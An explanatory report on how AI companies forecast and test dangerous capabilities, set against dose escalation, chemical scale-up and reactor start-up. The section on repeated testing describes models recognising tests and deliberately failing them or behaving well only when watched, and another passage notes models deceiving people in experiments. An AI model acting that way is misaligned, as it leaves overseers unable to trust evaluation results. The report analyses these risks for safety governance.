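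OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the company says it would first confirm that the risks had changed.

### What governments require

The European Union comes closest to making forecasts compulsory. Companies can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code's chapter on safety and security requires each signatory to define tiers of risk and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached.

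The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may use forecasts made jointly with other developers. Signatories must also act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. But the Code sets no probability or date at which an estimate alone would halt training. For now, the estimates may be useful as a record, since officials could compare each company's estimates with what happened.

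American states require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use as well as release. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Violations of a vague framework would be hard to prove. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules.

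New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check whether a company followed its testing schedule. None of these duties involves predicting when a model will become dangerous.

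The federal government has relied on access to finished models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is enough for software tests but too short for a human trial. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is in practice a licensing system. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which results would hold back a model.

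### Claude Opus 4: acting when a test cannot rule out danger

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against biological misuse. In one test of that next model, Claude Opus 4, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

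In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the red line. It had not concluded that the model had done so. The safeguards included filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, as well as tighter protection of the weights.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the company. If the test is too weak to show that a model is safe, the company applies the safeguards. Uncertain measurements then lead to caution instead of a delay in recognizing a danger.

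The February prediction was informal, with no percentage or date, and it gave about three months' notice. That was enough because Anthropic's teams were already building the planned safeguards when the company described them in October 2024. The case is a modest success for combining forecasting with testing, since the company used the forecast to prepare and the test to decide when to act.

The alarm may have been early. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices who used leading models from mid-2025 did not complete the central laboratory tasks more often than novices without them. If the alarm was false, it did Anthropic fairly little harm, since the company could still sell the model. The same rule would be much harder to follow if every unclear test led to a six-month pause.

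Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users with a jailbreak than from a stolen model. A company can also decide correctly that a model needs safeguards but fail to check that they are working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security researcher's blog.

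### Claude Mythos Preview: a decision outside the written rules

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability was more surprising, because it far exceeded the trend AISI had estimated in February 2026.

In April, Anthropic restricted the model to trusted defenders, who had about four months before a comparable open-weight model appeared.

Anthropic's policy does not seem to have had a hacking threshold that required this decision. The current version has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. The changelog lists no hacking threshold for the version in force that April either. That version took effect on April 2 and made explicit that the company was free to pause in situations the policy did not cover.

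Good judgment can therefore make up for a missing rule, at least when the test results are dramatic. But nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision from the policy, and another company's executives might have released the model. OpenAI does have a hacking threshold, and it based its response to Astra on that threshold. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level and immediately required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

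Testing worked in both cases because the most urgent remedies were quick. A company can restrict access to a model in a day. But neither company could use the results to improve its data-center security before the model existed, so both had to hope their existing protections were strong enough.

### Claude Mythos 5.2: one threshold cleared, another met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons.

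The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. This ability is very hard to test because experimenters cannot ask people to design a new pathogen, and there are too few specialists for large comparisons.

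Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. The doubt applies to frequent testing in general. A thorough test can establish that today's model lacks an ability, but it provides little evidence about the next model if the ability could arrive in a single generation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden change with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misalignment. More frequent tests would detect such a change sooner, but still only after it had happened.

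By contrast, Anthropic relied partly on a forecast in its decision on the AI research threshold. In the documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it believed this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a stock market filing, it announced that the company had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

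That admission is strong evidence against relying on tests alone for this danger. The measurements are also imprecise. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's unpublished figures. Such estimates are too uncertain for a company to tell 1.97 from 2.

The November decision is the clearest case so far of a company declaring a threshold met because of a forecast. Outsiders cannot check that forecast. Zinner noted that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Forecasts of future models' results were also among the evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish.

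Anthropic announced several restrictions on November 30. Constantin reported that the company would delay pretraining its next models from November until at least January to improve security and alignment first (*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on future ones.

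Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and the reports do not show that the threshold decision caused it. Still, the company stopped a pretraining run before it began, when there was no model to test. The 14-day wait is long enough to run METR's standard software tasks, but too short to build a new safeguard if the results are bad. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may extend it.

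Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also asked for a federal law that would apply similar limits to every company. One of the proposal's five principles would have companies assess the risks whenever they start training or internally deploy a new frontier model. An assessment at the start of training has to be a forecast, so such a law would raise the question of how accurate the forecast must be.

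### When more tests do not help

Testing more often reduces how much capability growth a company can miss between tests, but it doesn't reduce errors that affect every test in the same way.

One such error comes from tests that have become too easy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how this happened to the MMLU exam. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain mistakes, so honest scores cannot rise much above 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and running the exam more often would not show which of them is more capable.

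METR's tasks have a milder version of the problem. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

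Painter warned in early 2025 that companies would soon be unable to cite failed capability tests as evidence that their models were safe. He suggested that some commitments might need other triggers, such as how much people use a model or reports of incidents. Anthropic can no longer rely on failed tests for AI research, because its models now do too well on its best task-based tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The conclusion might still have been correct.

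Repeating a test also doesn't correct poor elicitation. If testers use the same weak software every month, they will underestimate the model each time.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests, or deliberately fails them, would produce misleadingly reassuring results. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Repeating a test normally makes it less likely that evaluators will miss a capability by chance, since a model that succeeds one time in ten will probably succeed at least once in 30 tries. Repetition doesn't help if the model recognizes the test every time and deliberately fails.

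Forecasts could help check test results. Suppose a forecast based on earlier models and the pretraining loss puts a new model's score at about 60% on a set of hacking exercises, and such forecasts are usually within 10 points. If the model scores 30%, the testers have good reason to check whether the software is broken or the model failed on purpose before they clear it. Without a forecast, they might accept the low score.

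### Thresholds that move

Even a correct test result leads to action only if the company stands by what it agreed the result would mean. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to honor thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count.

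Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research several times. In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic said it wanted to detect self-reinforcing AI progress, which had proved difficult to define. This explanation is plausible, and Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later. But the change also excluded one way of meeting the threshold when METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already met it.

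Companies have good reasons to revise their policies in some cases. Anthropic found that new research made its detailed testing methods outdated, and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. It also came to think that some early thresholds were misplaced. A company that could never correct its policy would waste effort on harmless abilities and overlook new dangers.

To prevent convenient revisions, some critics propose that companies carry out the if-then commitments they would have written several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI systems appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done such things in experiments. Under the proposal, companies would pause until safety researchers agreed on the necessary safeguards and the companies had put them in place. Supporters accept that people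 could dispute whether models had met each condition, but they think a company should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

People making these commitments in 2020 would have had no product launch to protect. But nobody wrote the commitments down, so today's critics have to imagine them, already knowing what models can do. Critics could choose conditions that models have met, just as a company can choose conditions that its model has not met. People in 2020 might also have chosen poor warning signs, as Anthropic came to think it had done with its 2023 autonomy tasks.

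Companies' published commitments are a firmer basis for comparison. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, sets out what the company then thought it should do if safeguards were not ready. Each time a company changes a threshold, it could publish what the old threshold would have required for the model in question. Readers could then see whether the revision had changed a decision, and take that into account when judging the company's reasons.

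## Drug trials, chemical plants and reactor start-up as precedents for scaling up in steps

People in other fields also have to take steps that could kill someone when no theory fully predicts the result. Drug developers raise the dose of a new medicine, chemical engineers move a reaction from a flask to a large vessel, and nuclear engineers add fuel to a new reactor until it sustains a chain reaction. They usually start small and use the measurements from each step to choose the next one. In several well-known accidents, the next step went beyond what the earlier measurements had covered.

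### Setting the first human dose

Researchers usually derive the first human dose of a drug from animal tests. They find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals, estimate the dose that would give a person the same exposure, and divide that dose by a safety factor. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), this factor should reflect how new the drug is, how steeply its effects rise with the dose, how well the animals represent humans, and how uncertain the estimates are. Researchers must explain their choice of factor in the trial's written plan, where regulators can question it.

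Drug developers can also start from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in a person, estimated partly from tests on human cells. *Immunocytokines in cancer*, a 2026 review, recommends this as the main method for drugs that strongly stimulate the immune system, because standard animal tests may not predict the harm. The two methods can also be used to check each other. For an experimental cancer antibody called ERY974, animal data and a tenfold safety factor gave a starting dose of 3.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, while laboratory data relevant to humans gave 4.9. The developers chose 3 nanograms per kilogram, according to *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*.

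### Raising the dose

Many cancer trials follow the *3+3 rule*. Doctors give three patients the same dose. If none has a serious toxic reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if none of the new patients has such a reaction. If two or more patients at one dose have such a reaction, the doctors stop raising the dose and usually recommend a lower one for later trials.

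The rule is simple, but it can easily miss a danger. If a dose harms a share p of patients, the chance that doctors will go on to a higher one is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² · (1 − p)³.

The chance that the trial moves on to a higher dose is 91% when the current dose harms 10% of patients, 49% when it harms 30%, and still 17% when it harms half. A harm that affects 2% of patients would almost never stop the trial. Doctors accept this because cancer patients may have few other options and the trial exposes only a few people at a time.

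The *continual reassessment method*, which statisticians introduced in 1990, uses a forecast to choose each dose. Doctors first guess the share s of patients that each dose will harm, then assume that the true share is s^b, where b is the same for every dose. After each patient, they update their estimate of b and give the next patient the dose whose predicted toxicity is closest to a target. Suppose the guesses for four doses are 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%, and the target is 20%. If b = 1, the next patient gets the third dose. If patients react worse than expected and b falls to 0.7, the predictions become 12%, 20%, 32% and 48%, so the next patient gets the second dose.

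This resembles refitting a scaling law after every new model, and it has a similar weakness. A single constant adjusts the whole curve, so the curve could fail to predict a reaction that appears suddenly at a high dose. Trials therefore commonly forbid skipping an untried dose, whatever the curve predicts.

Healthy volunteers have nothing to gain medically, so the European Medicines Agency wants more caution with them. Normally one person receives the drug first, and the researchers wait and review the results before treating the rest of the group. They must also review each group's results before treating the next group. Dosing stops if one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe but non-serious ones. The researchers may not give that dose again. They may extend a review if new data call for it and the trial plan allows it,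 but they need approval to shorten one.

### TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474

In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that strongly activates immune cells called T cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram a week for four weeks, according to *TGN1412*, a history of the drug. The men's dose was 500 times lower, or 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. All six developed a life-threatening immune reaction. According to *Living in LALA land?*, they survived, but some had permanent injuries.

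According to *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, the safety margin failed because humans and monkeys differ in where they carry the antibody's target, so the drug had an effect in people that monkeys could not have shown at any dose. The review also describes fialuridine, an antiviral drug that killed five people in a 1993 trial after tests in several species had given no sign of the danger. A larger safety factor protects against misjudging the size of an effect, but may do nothing about an effect that the tests cannot detect.

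The researchers had also treated all six men without waiting to see how the first one reacted. Waiting would probably have limited the harm to one person, though it would not have improved the forecast. According to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, the European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007 as a direct result of this one.

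The trial of BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France, went wrong at a later step. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams without a serious reaction. In January 2016, another group took 50 milligrams a day for five or six days. Six people had serious reactions and one died. Each dose was half the earlier maximum, but each person took 250 to 300 milligrams in total.

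Hundreds of people had taken other drugs that block the same enzyme without similar harm, and American and European regulators later concluded that BIA 10-2474 had damaged something other than its intended target, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. A forecaster who relied on those drugs' record would have been wrong about BIA 10-2474. Animal tests had given some warning. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports that some animals died as researchers raised the dose, and that weakness and poor coordination appeared even below the toxic doses.

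The 2017 guideline, which took effect in February 2018, extended the European rules to trials that combine several phases. Before giving repeated doses, researchers should review the single-dose results and normally check that single doses have already produced exposures as high as those they expect from repeated doses. AI companies take a similar step when they let a model that has passed short tests work for days as an agent.

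### Why a safe reaction can run away in a larger vessel

Many chemical reactions release heat, and heat makes them go faster. A large vessel loses heat less easily than a small flask. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that heat production grows with volume, while cooling depends on surface area. If a vessel becomes ten times as long, wide and tall, its volume grows 1,000-fold but its surface only 100-fold, so each square meter of wall has to remove ten times as much heat.

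A second problem is that heat production rises exponentially as the mixture gets hotter, while the cooling rate rises only linearly, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Above some temperature, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and it runs away.

Engineers can look for this danger without building a large vessel. In *calorimetry*, they measure the heat a small sample releases. To find out how bad a runaway reaction could be, they use a cell that, like a large vessel, loses very little heat, and record the temperature and pressure as the sample goes well past its intended temperature. Before building the full plant, they also use a *pilot plant*, a working plant of intermediate size, to check whether the cooling, mixing and controls can handle normal operation.

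### The T2 Laboratories explosion

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes a company that did neither properly. T2, a small firm in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive. One of its owners, a chemist, ran about 110 test batches in a one-liter reactor. The mixture sometimes needed heating but never cooling, and its temperature never went above 380°F. T2 then built a production plant around a 2,450-gallon reactor, about 9,300 times the volume. At that size, a vessel of the same shape would have produced about 21 times as much heat per unit of cooling surface.

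T2 had warning of the problem from its first full-scale batch, which released unexpected heat in January 2004. The fifth batch ran out of control, and in all, three of the first ten overheated. T2 added cooling to the first stage of the process and changed the recipe each time, so it could not isolate the cause. After the eleventh batch, it told investors that the plant was a success. In 2005 it made the batches a third larger, with no recorded analysis of how this would affect cooling.

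On December 19, 2007, during batch 175, the cooling most likely failed. The reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. Of the injured, 28 worked at other businesses nearby.

Investigators later tested the recipe in sealed cells. The intended reaction released heat at about 350°F, but above 390°F a second, much more violent reaction began between the sodium and the solvent. It raised the pressure by about 32,000 pounds per square inch per minute. The chemist's tests had stopped ten degrees below the temperature at which it began. T2's emergency vent opened at 400 pounds per square inch, by which point no vent of any size was likely to save the reactor. The Board found that the same vent, set to open at 75 pounds per square inch, would probably have released the pressure from the first reaction safely and prevented the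 second.

By then T2 had made 174 batches without an explosion. If the batches were independent and equally risky, that record would support 95% confidence that the chance of an explosion was below 1.7% per batch. At three batches a week, a risk just under that limit would still mean two or three explosions a year. The cooling had also worked in almost all of those batches, so the record provided little evidence about what would happen when the cooling failed. Similarly, a model's good behavior in ordinary use provides little evidence about what it would do after being jailbroken or stolen.

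A consultant had told T2 to carry out a formal study of possible failures, but the Board found no evidence that it did. The main federal rules for hazardous processes did not require one, because T2 used none of the listed chemicals and its mixture did not count as a flammable liquid.

### Forecasting a reactor's critical point

A reactor becomes *critical* when each splitting atom causes, on average, exactly one more to split. Operators want to reach this point slowly and know when it is coming. They place a neutron source in or near the core and count neutrons with detectors. Below the critical point, each neutron from the source starts a chain that dies out. As operators add fuel or withdraw the *control rods*, which absorb neutrons, the chains get longer and the count rises.

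The count itself is hard to extrapolate because it grows without limit near the critical point. Operators therefore plot its inverse:

1/M = CR₀ / CR

Here CR₀ is the count rate at the start, CR is the current rate, and M is the factor by which the rate has grown. The inverse, 1/M, falls to zero at the critical point, so extending a line through the latest measurements to zero gives a forecast of where that point is.

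The table uses the measurements from a training example in *Subcritical Multiplication*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook. The values in the last column come from extending a straight line through the two most recent points.

| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Neutrons counted per second | 1/M | Forecast critical point (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
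| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.3 |

The first forecast is about nine inches too high, which is the dangerous direction. The error does no harm because the operator withdraws the rods only two more inches before measuring again, and the next forecast is close. An early forecast can be badly wrong without causing harm if the next step is small compared with the error and the new measurement corrects it.

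The operator also has to wait between steps for the neutron count to settle, which usually takes one or two minutes, and longer near the critical point, according to *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, from the same handbook. An operator who read the count too early would get too low a number and think the critical point was further away than it is.

The start-up of an early university reactor in Raleigh, North Carolina, was planned in steps. Its designers predicted a critical mass of 715 grams of uranium-235, give or take 50. The undated *Procedure for Critical Experiment* called for the staff to add 400 grams, then about 100 at a time, and to forecast the critical mass again after each addition. Once the total was within 5% of the forecast, they would switch to small additions. Whoever added fuel had to be ready to withdraw the same amount immediately. One person would direct the experiment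 and do no manual work, and any participant who saw an unsafe step could ask the group to stop and discuss it.

### When theory or the plot is wrong

Reactor forecasts can be very accurate. *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors* (Bays, Jaradat and colleagues, 2024) surveys the start-up of six unusual designs. One was the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment in Tennessee, whose fuel was dissolved in liquid salt. Before loading, its engineers calculated a critical mass of 68.7 kilograms of uranium-235. After four large additions, the inverse-count plot indicated that the reactor was within 0.8 kilograms of critical, and the staff switched to capsules of 85 grams. After the seventh capsule, the plot indicated that one more would be enough. The eighth made the reactor critical in June 1965, at 69.6 kilograms, 1.3% above the original calculation.

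Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor was harder to predict. Two sets of computer codes predicted that it would need 16 columns of fuel, plus or minus one, to become critical, but it needed 19. The engineers had built a separate low-power assembly to check their codes. They later traced much of the error to impurities in the graphite and simplifications in the models. The same wrong figures had gone into both sets of codes, so their agreement did not protect against the error. The error was in the safe direction. An equal error in the other direction would have made the reactor critical at 13 columns, and only the measurements during loading would have alerted the staff.

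At the Fort St. Vrain reactor in Colorado, the plot of the inverse neutron count was misleading. Detectors outside the core mainly picked up neutrons from its outer part, so the count depended on which control rods the operators had moved. The inverse count fell slowly at first and then faster, so a straight line through the early points would have put the critical point too far away. The staff responded by restricting how the rods could move. An AI ability that stays near chance and then emerges quickly causes the same kind of forecasting error.

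Forecasts become much more accurate when people restart the same machine many times. *Methodology for Accurately Predicating the Estimated Critical Rod Positions for Hot Startups* (Peters, 2022) compared predicted and actual rod positions at a research reactor in Missouri. The largest error in the eight weeks it lists from 2013 was 1.5%. Even so, the training text *Approach to Critical* (2004) teaches operators not to rely on such predictions, calling them "no substitute for a safe startup procedure" that works without them.

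Once the reactor reaches the critical point, engineers raise its power in stages, with a *hold point* at each. They test every safety system at a power low enough that nobody's safety depends on it, and go higher only if all the systems pass. At 20 megawatts, the Japanese team found that a plate supporting the core would exceed its limit of 470°C at the full 30 megawatts. They investigated the cause, analyzed the plate again and raised the limit to 530°C. A threshold can move for good reasons even in a nuclear plant, though here the engineers found the problem before full power and could explain it physically.

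### How AI training compares

| | Drug trial | Chemical plant | Reactor start-up | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable warning variable | Symptoms and blood tests, sometimes too late | Temperature and pressure | Neutron count | Test scores, with no agreed link to harm |
| Known mechanism | Often incomplete | Usually, after proper testing | Yes | Mostly not |
| Ability to stop | Doctors can stop dosing but may not undo the harm | Only before the runaway outpaces the cooling | Control rods stop the chain reaction quickly | Easy to stop a run, but the weights remain |
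| Harm confined to the trial | Mostly to volunteers | No, as at T2 | Largely, at very low power | No, if someone steals or misuses the model |
| Independent authority | Regulators and ethics committees | Incomplete, as at T2 | Nuclear regulator | Limited, and mostly after training |

The reactor procedure is the closest precedent for gating training with a forecast, and a company could imitate it within a single training run. At each checkpoint, the company would refit an emergence law and estimate how much more training the ability needs. If it expected the ability to emerge at four times the computing power used so far, it might train to only twice the current amount and then measure again. Measuring after each small step would correct many errors in the forecast, as it did in the table of rod positions.

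They would not correct all of them. Leaving out a single checkpoint ruined one of Snell and colleagues' forecasts. Reactor operators also know exactly what the inverse count will be at the critical point, whereas nobody knows what test score corresponds to a 10% chance that a novice could make a biological weapon. A reactor's physics stays the same from one measurement to the next, while an AI company may change the training data halfway through and then add reinforcement learning and better tools.

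Drug trials are a better match because the human body, like a large neural network, can respond in ways that nobody predicted from smaller or simpler systems. Drug researchers therefore expose one person first and wait. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research has a similar purpose. However, a volunteer's bad reaction is usually visible, while a model that recognizes a test could hide its abilities.

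The largest difference is who gets hurt. An unreleased AI model can harm the public, which is why METR rejected the comparison with cars. The same objection applies to drug trials, where volunteers who agreed to the risk bear most of it. The T2 chemical plant accident is a closer precedent in this respect, because most of the people injured had no part in the company's decisions.

Other writers think AI companies can still borrow methods from hazardous industries, such as the explicit safety margins and risk limits that Stelling and colleagues looked for. Companies could adopt both without a complete theory of how their models work. The comparison with T2 also supports deliberately testing beyond normal conditions, as chemists do with calorimetry. For AI, this means thoroughly eliciting a model's capabilities under tight security.

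Independent approval is harder for an AI company to copy because the company cannot supply it alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects plants to show that pumps and valves work before relying on them for safety. In Europe, drug researchers need approval for a substantial amendment to exceed the maximum exposure in their plan, even if the results so far look good. By contrast, an AI company can usually raise its own warning threshold by publishing a new version of its policy.
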